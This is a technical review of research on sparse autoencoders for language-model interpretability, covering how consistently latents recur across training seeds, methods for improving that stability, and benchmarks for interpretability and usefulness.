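Training several seeds takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tested whether they could predict from a single run which of its latents would recur. They computed six statistics for each latent and trained a simple classifier on them. The most informative statistic was neighbor crowding, the mean cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary.

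They measured accuracy by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5. At k = 64 after a billion tokens, the results were:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| How often the latent is active | 0.610 |
| Mean value when active | 0.780 |
| Increase in error when the latent is removed | 0.802 |
| Neighbor crowding | 0.816 |
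| All six statistics | 0.869 |

Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur, the reverse of what Lim and colleagues expected. They had reasoned that training would have to recover an isolated direction with every seed but would have more freedom in a crowded region.

Two checks make it unlikely that crowded latents match more often just because they have more chances to find something within the threshold. When Lim and colleagues rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence, crowding no longer predicted matching. Matched latents were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, perhaps because crowded regions hold concepts important enough that every run learns several latents for them.

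This seems to conflict with the idea that unstable latents are different bases for a shared subspace, since such latents would probably be close together. The two findings are compatible if the subspace is as large as the GPT-2 measurements imply, because 450 dimensions leave plenty of room for isolated directions.

The classifier carries over to other models in the Pythia family. Trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.819 on Pythia-410M, where a classifier trained on that model's own labels scored 0.831. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 with the statistics rescaled for that model and 0.414, worse than guessing, without rescaling. It also did poorly when trained on an early checkpoint and applied to a late one. All the tests used TopK. OrtSAE and C²R are designed to push neighbouring directions apart, so crowding may mean something different in their dictionaries, and the classifier would need new labels.

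### The same dictionary with different codes

Two runs can learn identical dictionaries and still activate different latents on the same text, because one activation vector can have several sparse codes, as in the food and money example. Suppose both runs learn all four latents from that example: food, money, restaurant reviews along (2, 1) and grocers' accounts along (1, 2). The activation vector (1, 1) is one unit each of food and money, or a third of a unit each of the other two. If one encoder produces the first code and the other produces the second, the IoU for a text with this activation vector is zero, even though the dictionaries match exactly.

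The impossibility theorem of Nelson and colleagues uses the same idea. Their proof builds a dictionary in which two different pairs of latents span the same plane, so either pair can reproduce whatever an encoder reconstructs in that plane. At least one of the two resulting codes must differ from the original encoder's code.

The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but not that training finds them. Its alternative encoder can also be any continuous function, including one that a single-layer encoder could not compute. Measurements on trained autoencoders make the theorem relevant. For TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents and k = 40, matched decoder directions had a mean cosine of 0.813, but the IoU of the codes was only 0.398, which corresponds to about 23 of the 40 active latents in common. Autoencoders for the image model DINOv2 had almost the same mean cosine, 0.836,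 but a higher IoU of 0.519.

Some of the disagreement on Pythia must come from the dictionaries, which were similar but not identical. The simple encoder doesn't seem to be the cause, because the IoU fell to 0.350 when Nelson and colleagues replaced it with a classical algorithm that searches for a good code for each input. Lim and colleagues found high correlations between matched latents, which suggests that stable latents behave consistently and that the mismatch is concentrated in the others. A claim about which latents are active on a particular text needs a check on the codes as well as the dictionary.

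### Is disagreement a fault?

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find the language model's own basic units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Disagreement between seeds counts against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested the other two properties by comparing autoencoders of different sizes.

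For completeness, they inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some latents made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller dictionary already covered the same content. Others improved it, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. A GPT-2 autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", for example, and nothing in the autoencoder with 768 latents came close. (The usual threshold of 0.7 has one of its sources here. On GPT-2 it roughly separated latents that helped from latents that hurt. For two Gemma autoencoders Leask and colleagues used 0.4.)

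To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the latents were not simply sums of them. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

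Paulo and Belrose similarly conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a list of what the model uses. Song and colleagues answer that a useful division is more valuable if it is stable, because researchers can then reuse descriptions from one run to the next and claims about safety don't depend on an arbitrary seed. This seems right, but it assumes that better training could remove the instability.

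*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why two runs might capture the same concept with different latents. Some concepts vary continuously, and the model represents them as a curve or surface instead of a single direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop. A loop spans at least two dimensions, and covering a plane takes at least three directions because latent values can't be negative. One run might place them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and another at 60, 180 and 300. Either set can reconstruct every point in the plane with at most two active latents. But every best-match cosine is 0.5, which is too low to count as shared, so the measured agreement is zero. If each run used four directions at right angles instead, every best-match cosine would be at least about 0.71 however the sets were rotated, and all four would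 count as shared.

In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments on Llama, autoencoders spread such concepts over more latents than the geometry required. Among the latents for years, some activated once every ten years and others activated for particular decades. The experiments varied the type, size and sparsity of the autoencoder, so they did not test the explanation of seed dependence, which is an implication of the theory.

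Spare capacity is another harmless cause of disagreement between runs. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 latents on synthetic data built from 80 true features. The autoencoders recovered the true features well, with a mean cosine of 0.95, but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77 because each run used the extra latents differently.

A low score can mean that a run missed a concept, divided a shared subspace differently, or had more latents than it needed. Comparing subspaces can help distinguish these cases. If a group of unmatched latents spans the same subspace in both runs, it makes more sense to interpret the group than its individual members. If a latent, perhaps the one for Supreme Court citations, has no counterpart even at the subspace level, one of the runs probably missed a concept.

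### Why a stable latent can still be wrong

Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a minimum requirement because, they argue, two different accounts of a model's mechanism can't both be correct. But the loop example shows that two different dictionaries can sometimes both be adequate. The greater danger is mistaking agreement between runs for confirmation that their shared account is correct, which is easy to do.

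All the runs minimise the same loss on the same data, so they share whatever errors lower that loss. Absorption, for example, lowers the sparsity penalty with any seed. If every run learns a latent that fires on words starting with S but not on "short", that latent's reappearance probability will be close to 1 despite the error.

Choosing sparsity by stability alone could mislead. On GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 11.8% at k = 80 to 5.3% at k = 32, which would favour the lowest k. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 makes latents mix several features, and a mixture that lowers the error in one run will also lower it in the next. Song and colleagues suggest using PW-MCC to choose k, because in their synthetic data it fell when k was too large or too small. The GPT-2 results had no such peak in the range tested. Song and colleagues' main synthetic tests also had no features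 that imply one another, which are the kind that produce absorption.

More reproducible features can be less interpretable. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time it is run on the same data, apart from their signs, but Cunningham and colleagues found those directions harder to interpret than the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

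## Training for features that recur across seeds

Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK has the strongest evidence, relative to its tradeoffs, of the changes that make latents recur across seeds. Other methods penalise the encoder's weights or the angles between latents, link several runs during training, fix part of the dictionary's structure in advance, or combine finished dictionaries. Several of these improve stability but worsen reconstruction or discard most of the dictionary, and some have not been tested directly on language models.

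### When the most important latents recur least

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several language models, the latents that matter most to the model recur across runs less often than latents overall. They set each latent to zero in turn and ranked the latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose. In GPT-2, 46.6% of all live latents had a match in another run, but only 5.5% of the top 50 did.

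This seems compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that removing stable latents damaged GPT-2 far more than removing unstable ones, because they removed random samples from each group and the reversal affects only the top of the ranking. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found that more important latents were slightly more likely to recur. The top of the ranking still matters because researchers usually look there for latents to study.

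The cause is massive activations, unusually large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions, often the first. They are so large that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. TopK autoencoders reconstruct this direction from a different set of latents in each run.

The same direction inflates explained variance. If it carries a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained share. This factor is about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B, where autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

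### One aligned latent or two tilted ones

Suppose the activation vector is a·v, where v is the dominant direction (with length one) and a is its strength. A latent that points along v reproduces the vector with the value a. Two latents tilted by an angle θ to either side can also reproduce it:

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u
d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. If both latents have the value a/(2 cos θ), their u parts cancel and the sum is a·v, with a total activation of a/cos θ. At 60 degrees, cos θ is ½, so each latent needs the value a and the total is 2a.

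| | One aligned latent | Two latents at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Total activation | a | 2a |
| L1 cost | λa | 2λa |
| Error after removing one latent | a² | a² |

An L1 penalty therefore favours the aligned latent. The TopK loss is the same for both solutions if k allows two active latents, and it doesn't determine θ or u either. If two runs learn perpendicular u directions, their tilted latents have a cosine of cos² 60°, or 0.25, well below the usual 0.7 threshold for a match.

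The tilted latents also look more important than they are. Removing one of the two leaves the other's u part uncancelled, which accounts for three quarters of the error. At steeper angles, removing one can cause more error than removing both. When cos θ is ¼, the error is 4a² for removing one and a² for removing both. Delisle and Tan checked for this effect in four models by removing only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole latent.

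The real dictionaries for the ten models each had 38 to 106 such latents, many more than two. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, these latents made up about 63 of the 64 active latents on tokens with massive activations.

### Adding L1 to TopK

Delisle and Tan added β(z₁ + … + zₘ) to the loss of TopK autoencoders with 3,072 latents at a middle layer of GPT-2. They also tried removing the dominant direction before training. Each row gives the average over five seeds, with "outside error" for the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction:

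| Version | Top 50 shared | All live latents shared | L0 | Outside error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.0 | 13.9% |
| β = 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 64.0 | 13.9% |
| β = 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.8 | 13.9% |
| β = 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.5 | 13.9% |
| Direction removed | 65.8% | 44.3% | 63.8 | 13.7% |
| Direction removed, β = 0.3 | 94.8% | 57.8% | 63.4 | 13.7% |

The L1 penalty adds almost no computation to a training step, and at these weights any shrinkage was too small to raise the error. Unlike removing the direction, the penalty also helped the rest of the dictionary.

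The two-latent picture doesn't fully explain this result, because it predicts that aligned latents will replace tilted ones. Instead, the number of moderately tilted latents rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. However, 72% of them now had a match in another run, compared with 3% before. A likely reason is that many combinations of latents can reconstruct an activation vector, but usually only one has the smallest total activation. That would apply to other directions as well as the dominant one.

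An experiment with Gated autoencoders on GPT-2 supports the idea that the penalty has to act on the latents' values. With the usual Gated penalty, which acts on the gates, only 11% of the top 50 latents recurred across seeds. Adding a small penalty that could change only the magnitude parameters raised this to 89%. When the same added penalty could change only the shared encoder directions, 10% recurred.

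A suitable β depends on the training settings. On Pythia-1.4B, β = 0.1 was enough for 94% of the top 50 to recur. With β = 1, sharing across the dictionary was 79.4%, compared with 62.5% without the penalty, and the outside error rose only slightly, from 22.8% to 23.4%. But at β = 10, the average L0 collapsed to about 8 and the outside error reached 53.5%. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with slightly different training settings, β = 0.3 left only 53 live latents. Increasing β gradually while watching L0 and the number of live latents is safer.

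### Removing the dominant direction

To remove the direction, one estimates it from a sample of activation vectors (50,000 in these experiments) and subtracts each vector's component along it. The autoencoder trains on what remains. One then adds the component back to the reconstruction before passing the result to the language model, so later layers still receive it.

In the models with the reversed ranking, this raised sharing among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The outside error fell by 1–5% in most models and by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B. On Qwen, the reconstructions also did 44% less damage to the model's predictions. The method stores one extra number per token, but when Delisle and Tan lowered k by one to compensate, Qwen kept almost all the gain in reconstruction.

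Removing the dominant direction had much less effect on the share of latents across the whole dictionary that recurred between seeds. For TopK autoencoders, this share was between 44% and 68% in every model, with or without the direction, so removing it mainly changes which latents rank highest. For autoencoders trained with L1 alone, the share was roughly 70% to 85%. All of these runs reused the same five million activation vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues found that latents continue to stabilize over much longer training, so some of the remaining disagreement might disappear with more data.

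Removing the direction requires retraining and leaves no latent to describe what the direction does. A third option is to initialize one latent along the direction. On GPT-2 this raised sharing among the top 50 to 68%, but it also raised the outside error from 14.9% to 16.5% and reduced the number of live latents from 2,864 to 2,106.

For an existing dictionary, it is enough to exclude from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine with the direction is at least 0.01. This removed at most 4% of live latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred across seeds. The new top 50 also worked better for steering. In Pythia-1.4B, edits with five latents from the original ranking never correctly switched the model's preferred verb from "is" to "are", while edits with five from the filtered ranking did so in 32% of cases.

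Whitening addresses the problem more broadly by rescaling activation space so that every direction has about the same variance. On Qwen, it lowered the outside error about as much as removing the direction did, but multiplied the total error by 2.4. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar trade-off on GPT-2 using a loss that interpolates between ordinary and whitened error. More whitening reduced the number of unstable latents but greatly lowered explained variance.

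Some layers don't need this treatment. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction carried only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 recurred without it. The two Gemma 2 models also had high recurrence rates before treatment. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token was enough to lower the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

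### Penalising the weights

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, leave the latent values alone and penalise the autoencoder's weights:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖W‖² + ‖D‖²)

‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the encoder matrix, and ‖D‖² is the same for the decoder. Because the decoder columns have length one, ‖D‖² is constant and only the encoder term affects training. In plain gradient descent, this term shrinks every encoder row by a fixed proportion at each step, unless the gradient from the reconstruction loss offsets it. A rarely active latent gets little gradient from that loss, so its encoder row shrinks. This also shrinks its pre-activation, making it even less likely to reach the top k.

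The experiments used TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with three seeds and four values of k from 40 to 320. With λ = 0.0001, the share of live latents that matched across seeds under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, only 1,699 latents were alive at k = 40.

The gain is smaller in absolute terms, from fewer than 330 recurring latents (under 2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). Smaller dictionaries also tend to agree more, so the comparison needs a control of the same size, which Jedryszek and Crook did not train. They suspect that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 latents would learn largely similar ones. The baseline is also surprisingly low, since Paulo and Belrose found 42% agreement by the same rule on Pythia-160M with a dictionary twice as large. The penalty may therefore have partly made up for a weak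 training recipe.

The surviving latents were better for steering. Among latents with a valid description, 13.0% of steering attempts succeeded with the penalty, compared with 6.3% without it. But the description step failed for 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised autoencoder and for none of the others. Counting those 115 as failures would lower the penalised autoencoder's success rate to 8.0%.

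The penalty adds almost no computation. Its main drawback is the loss of latents, possibly including some for rare concepts that someone wants to find. Its effect also depends on the rest of the training setup. On images of handwritten digits, the L2 penalty raised strict sharing from 1.7% to 22.5% when the encoder started as the transpose of the decoder and the decoder columns had length one, but only to 2.9% without these two measures.

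### Conditioning the dictionary

Nelson and colleagues want each activation vector to have only one plausible sparse code, so that runs with the same dictionary also agree on which latents are active. Their criterion comes from the restricted isometry property, which requires a reconstruction to have about the same length as its code:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

This helps because, when two latents have nearly the same direction, their values can change considerably while the reconstruction hardly changes. With a cosine of 0.99, for example, adding (1, −1) to their values changes the code by a squared length of 2 but the reconstruction by only 0.02, because the two directions nearly cancel. With a cosine near zero, the same addition would change the reconstruction by a squared length of about 2.

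Checking every possible combination of latents is infeasible. The approximate version checks only combinations that the data produces. For each input, training takes the set S of the 2k latents with the largest pre-activations and penalises

R = (1/|S|) × sum of cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all ordered pairs i ≠ j in S

For two latents with cosine c, the sum is 2c² and the set has two members, so R = c². OrtSAE also penalises squared cosines, but only between each latent and its nearest neighbour, whether or not the two respond to the same inputs.

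Nelson and colleagues prove that two runs will have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if this condition holds, reconstruction error is low, and the codes are varied enough. After a conference accepted the paper, they checked the proof by computer, found that the assumption about variety was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one. The guarantee becomes exact only as the error approaches zero, and the error of real autoencoders is far from zero.

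Their full method also allows negative latent values and keeps the k values that are largest in absolute value. A single latent can then represent both a direction and its opposite, which takes two latents in an ordinary autoencoder. Another version replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps. The table shows these changes separately for autoencoders with 4,096 latents and k = 40. Code overlap is the IoU from the previous section.

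| Version | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: code overlap | Pythia-160M: dictionary cosine | DINOv2: code overlap | DINOv2: dictionary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.519 | 0.836 |
| Signed codes | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.524 | 0.862 |
| Signed codes and penalty | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.585 | 0.846 |
| The same with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.356 | 0.807 |

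On Pythia, the improvement comes from signed codes, which raise the number of shared active latents from about 23 of 40 to about 31. Adding the penalty lowers that number to about 28. On the image model, the penalty increases code overlap, while signed codes make little difference to it.

As designed, the penalty lowered R on Pythia, from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.103 expected from random directions. When a classical algorithm chose the codes instead of the trained encoder, the penalty raised code overlap on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472. The dictionary therefore made unique codes easier to find, but the trained encoder did not find them. A better encoder should have solved this. It did on synthetic data, where code overlap reached 0.997, but on real activations it gave the lowest error and the least agreement.

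The penalty adds negligible computation, and the five-step encoder adds 10% to 15% to training time. Signed codes are harder to interpret, since each latent needs an explanation for both its positive and its negative values, which need not be opposites in meaning. They also lowered the score for spurious correlation removal from 0.381 to 0.330, although Nelson and colleagues note that this test may favour autoencoders in which zero means a concept is absent.

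### Rewarding agreement between parallel runs

The most direct approach is to make agreement part of the loss. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train several autoencoders at the same time and add

α × average over pairs of autoencoders of (1 − M)

where M is the mean best-match cosine between their dictionaries. They call this Mutual Feature Regularization. It also restarts an autoencoder with new random weights if too many of its latents are inactive early in training.

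The motivation came from synthetic data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions. Latents that were more similar across two ordinary runs tended to be closer to a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. However, around 15 latents per autoencoder had close matches in the other run but resembled no true feature, and most were rarely active. Restarting runs with many inactive latents reduced the number of such latents. The full method recovered more of the true features than ordinary training.

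The penalty allows several latents to share one match. In the three-latent example from the previous section, A3 had no good match in run B. Training could lower the penalty by turning A3 towards B1, even though A1 and A2 already match B1. Only the reconstruction loss discourages such duplicates.

On GPT-2, Marks and colleagues trained five autoencoders together, each with 3,072 latents and a different k. Compared with separate training, reconstruction error fell by 17.5% at k = 6 but rose by 8.6% at k = 30. They report 21% and 8% because they divide by the error with the penalty instead of the baseline error. GPT-2's prediction loss improved at every k, but from a poor starting point. It was 3.12 without an autoencoder and between 9.4 and 10.8 with any of the reconstructions, while guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give 10.8. The autoencoders were trained on only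 two million tokens.

These experiments also didn't measure whether the method makes latents recur on GPT-2. Agreement among autoencoders trained together would be weak evidence, because the loss rewards it. A proper test would train two separate groups with new seeds and compare them. The method also requires a lot of memory and compute for one with so little evidence. Training keeps several autoencoders in memory at once and compares every pair of latents at each step, which takes a lot of compute for large dictionaries.

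### Building in structure

Constraining the decoder directions can also reduce disagreement between seeds. Archetypal autoencoders require each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors or of points derived from them. This improved stability in vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations but could not get competitive reconstruction, so there is little reason to choose it for a language model yet.

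Ordered autoencoders extend the Matryoshka idea from a few groups of latents to every single latent. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, minimise

Σₗ p(l) ‖x − x̂(l)‖²

where x̂(l) is the reconstruction from the first l latents and p(l) is the weight on that length. This could help when several sets of directions cover the same subspace. If activation vectors in a plane vary more along one axis than the other, many pairs of directions can reconstruct them, but only one direction does best alone. The first latent therefore has to take that direction, much as in principal component analysis.

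Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem that the loss recovers the true dictionary in order of how often its features occur. The theorem makes the strong assumption that the data come exactly from a dictionary in which every sparse code is unique. Under that assumption, a plain autoencoder with zero error would recover the same directions, so the ordered loss adds only the order.

The proof of that order seems to need another assumption about strength. Suppose two features are at right angles, one with strength 0.1 on half of all tokens and the other with strength 10 on 1% of them. Leaving out the first adds an average squared error of 0.005 and leaving out the second adds 1, so the rarer feature comes first under this loss.

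On synthetic data, the ordered autoencoder's latents had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true features, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary autoencoder. The results on Gemma-2-2B were weaker. With 4,096 latents, the early ones were more stable than in Matryoshka autoencoders, but this advantage reversed somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. Average stability was lower, and reconstruction was slightly worse. The method is better suited to finding a short list of reproducible latents than to using the whole dictionary.

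HierarchicalTopK, a looser constraint, improved stability on GPT-2. It trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, 71.6% of its latents were stable and 2.8% unstable, compared with 52.2% and 9.8% for TopK at the same L0 of 64. Its explained variance was lower, at 0.876 compared with 0.892 for TopK.

### Fixing how often latents activate

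*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) controls sparsity by adjusting each latent's bias instead of using a penalty or TopK. Its method, group bias adaptation, divides the latents into equal groups and gives each group a target activation frequency. The first group's target might be 10% of tokens, and each later group's target is half the previous group's, so that some latents can learn common features and others can learn rare ones.

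Ordinary training updates everything except the offsets. About every 50 steps, a separate rule adjusts those:

1. If a latent is active more often than its target, the rule lowers its offset by a small fraction of its largest recent pre-activation.
2. If a latent is active on fewer than one token in a million, the rule raises its offset by a small fraction of the average of these largest values in its group.
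3. Otherwise the offset stays the same.

The targets limit L0 indirectly, although Chen and colleagues describe the method as free of tuning. With ten groups starting at 10%, the average target is about 2%, which would cap L0 at roughly 330 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. Lowering L0 requires changing the targets or the dictionary size.

A recovery theorem for the method shows that training finds every true feature if each activation vector is a sparse sum of features with non-negative strengths and several other conditions hold. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues instead describes autoencoders that have already reached a low error. The proof for this method covers a simplified version of the algorithm, and nobody knows how closely a language model's activations fit the assumptions.

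In experiments on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues report that reconstruction was comparable to TopK at the same sparsity and that latents were more consistent across seeds. The rule adds little computation because it needs only two running statistics per latent. Its main drawback is a less familiar training loop with more settings.

The training data can also matter. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work that trains autoencoders on text written by the language model itself, because outside text may be partly unfamiliar to the model. These autoencoders reportedly agreed better across seeds. However, generating the text takes computation, and a dictionary trained on it could miss concepts that the model recognises but seldom writes about. This would matter most for studying how a model handles unusual inputs.

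### Combining finished dictionaries

It is also possible to accept the disagreement between runs and keep only what recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Train several autoencoders with different seeds.
2. Pool their latents one at a time, skipping any latent whose cosine with one already in the pool is 0.7 or more.
3. Estimate how often each pooled latent reappears across the runs.
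4. Start a new autoencoder from the 16,384 most recurrent latents and train it briefly, on about two million tokens.

On layer 7 of GPT-2, the new autoencoder had almost the same explained variance as an ordinary one and many fewer unstable latents. A modest number of source runs was enough. When the new autoencoder started from the least recurrent latents instead, it did worse than one that started from random weights and trained for equally long. Benchmark results were mixed:

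| | Ordinary TopK | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing the latents for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts unaffected.

During the final training, some latents drifted towards directions that recur less often, so those directions must help reconstruction. Longer training could undo more of the gain. Pooling also removes any concept that only a few runs find, such as Supreme Court case citations, which Paulo and Belrose found in one run but not another. Most of the extra work is training every source autoencoder in full, though a project that already has several seeds has done most of this.

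Attribution-guided distillation, described by Jedryszek and Crook, narrows the dictionary much further by selecting latents over repeated training cycles. Each cycle trains a Matryoshka autoencoder and scores every latent by its value times the gradient of the language model's prediction loss. The next cycle keeps the encoder directions of the highest-scoring latents frozen and retrains the rest of the autoencoder. Out of about 65,000 latents, 197 persisted across the cycles.

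Persistence here is weaker evidence than recurrence across independent seeds, because a latent whose encoder direction carries over doesn't have to be learned again and only has to keep scoring well. The scores can also favour the wrong latents in models with massive activations. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by a similar gradient score, only 12.5% of the top 50 recurred in another run, compared with 83.5% after they removed the dominant direction. Distillation on such a model could therefore freeze an arbitrary set of tilted latents in the first cycle. Each cycle also requires a full training run, plus gradients through the language model.

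## Testing whether features are interpretable, robust and useful

A latent can recur in every training run and still be hard to describe, fail to activate on many of the texts that fit its description, or have no useful effect when someone steers the model with it. Researchers test for each of these problems separately. The best autoencoder often differs from test to test, and an autoencoder can score well on any of them for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure.

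### Automated interpretability

Nobody can read the texts that activate tens of thousands of latents, so researchers have a language model do it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a public set of eight tests, score 1,000 live latents per autoencoder as follows:

1. They run the autoencoder on 2 million tokens and collect passages that activate the latent. Some have its highest values, and others come from sampling in proportion to its value.
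2. GPT-4o-mini reads these passages, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description.
3. A language model then receives the description and 14 unmarked passages in random order. Two have the latent's highest values, two come from sampling by value, and ten are random.
4. The model predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is the share it gets right.

A model that always answered "no" would be right about the ten random passages, provided none of them activates the latent, and would score 0.71. A score of 0.8 is only about a third of the way from 0.71 to a perfect score.

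Descriptions that are too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" got a high score on an older version of the test, because random passages rarely include the other uses of "stop" that would expose the mistake.

Descriptions that are too narrow can also score well. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that activates on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, both of which are rare. A random set of test passages will probably contain neither, so a description that mentions only Socrates gets a perfect score. Adding passages that activate the latent, as SAEBench does, helps only if they include mentions of both.

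An autoencoder's overall interpretability score is usually the plain average over its latents, which can hide the worst ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a Google DeepMind report from March 2025, describe an extreme case in which a few thousand uninterpretable latents do all the reconstruction, while many more interpretable ones each activate only on one pair of words. The average score would be nearly perfect, although uninterpretable latents would dominate the code for every token. Weighting each latent's score by how often it is active corrects this.

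The weighting mattered when Smith and colleagues tested a new penalty for JumpReLU autoencoders. The L0 penalty depends only on the average frequency of latents, so one latent that is active on 20% of tokens costs as much as twenty that are active on 1%. The new penalty makes common latents cost more, in effect

λ Σ fᵢ(1 + fᵢ/f₀)

where fᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, and f₀ sets the frequency at which the extra cost becomes large. With f₀ = 0.1, a latent that is active on 20% of tokens costs three times as much as under L0, and one that is active on 1% costs 1.1 times as much. The penalty removed most of the very common latents and raised the reconstruction error only slightly. The plain average of the interpretability scores showed no clear benefit, but the weighted average tended to be higher than for standard JumpReLU. Smith and colleagues warn that the penalty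 may simply divide a common, obscure latent into several rarer ones that are just as obscure.

Randomly initialised models other than GPT-2 can also produce good scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, autoencoders trained on random versions of Pythia models of many sizes often score about as well as those trained on the real models.

### Texts that should activate a latent

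Descriptions of a latent are based on texts that activate it, so they give little information about similar texts that don't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and ask it for ten new ones with the same property. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. The procedure uses no written description, so a vague description can't cause low sensitivity.

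The test used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million latents. Of the 1,347 sampled latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. The new passages seem to have been fair tests. People compared 62 of the passages that failed to activate their latent with real examples and rated 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

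The problem may be more common than these numbers suggest, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often stopped activating when the passages were shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of the original sample and probably favoured simple latents. Larger dictionaries also had lower average sensitivity in all seven types of autoencoder they compared.

Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity. The absorption metric requires a labelled concept, such as the first letter of a word. The sensitivity test works for any latent with enough examples, but it can't distinguish absorption from other causes of low sensitivity.

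### The tests in SAEBench

Loss recovered is the forgiving measure on which the largest GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2%. If H is the original prediction loss, H* the loss with reconstructions and H₀ the loss with vectors of zeros, the score is

(H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

For example, if the loss is 3 originally, 3.5 with reconstructions and 12 with zeros, the score is 8.5/9, or 94%, even though an increase of 0.5 is more than four times what BatchTopK caused in Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40. Zeros increase the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well, so the increase in loss from using reconstructions is more informative.

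For each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, sparse probing picks the latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative texts, trains a classifier on them, and measures its accuracy on new texts. For example, it checks whether a single latent can be used to distinguish French text from text in other languages. Different autoencoders get similar scores, and the test covers only labelled concepts.

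For spurious correlation removal, a classifier might learn to recognise professors from biographies in which every professor was a man. The test then sets a few gender latents, usually 20, to zero and measures how much the classifier improves. A good score may not require latents that represent gender in any deep sense. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, according to Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who helped develop the original task.

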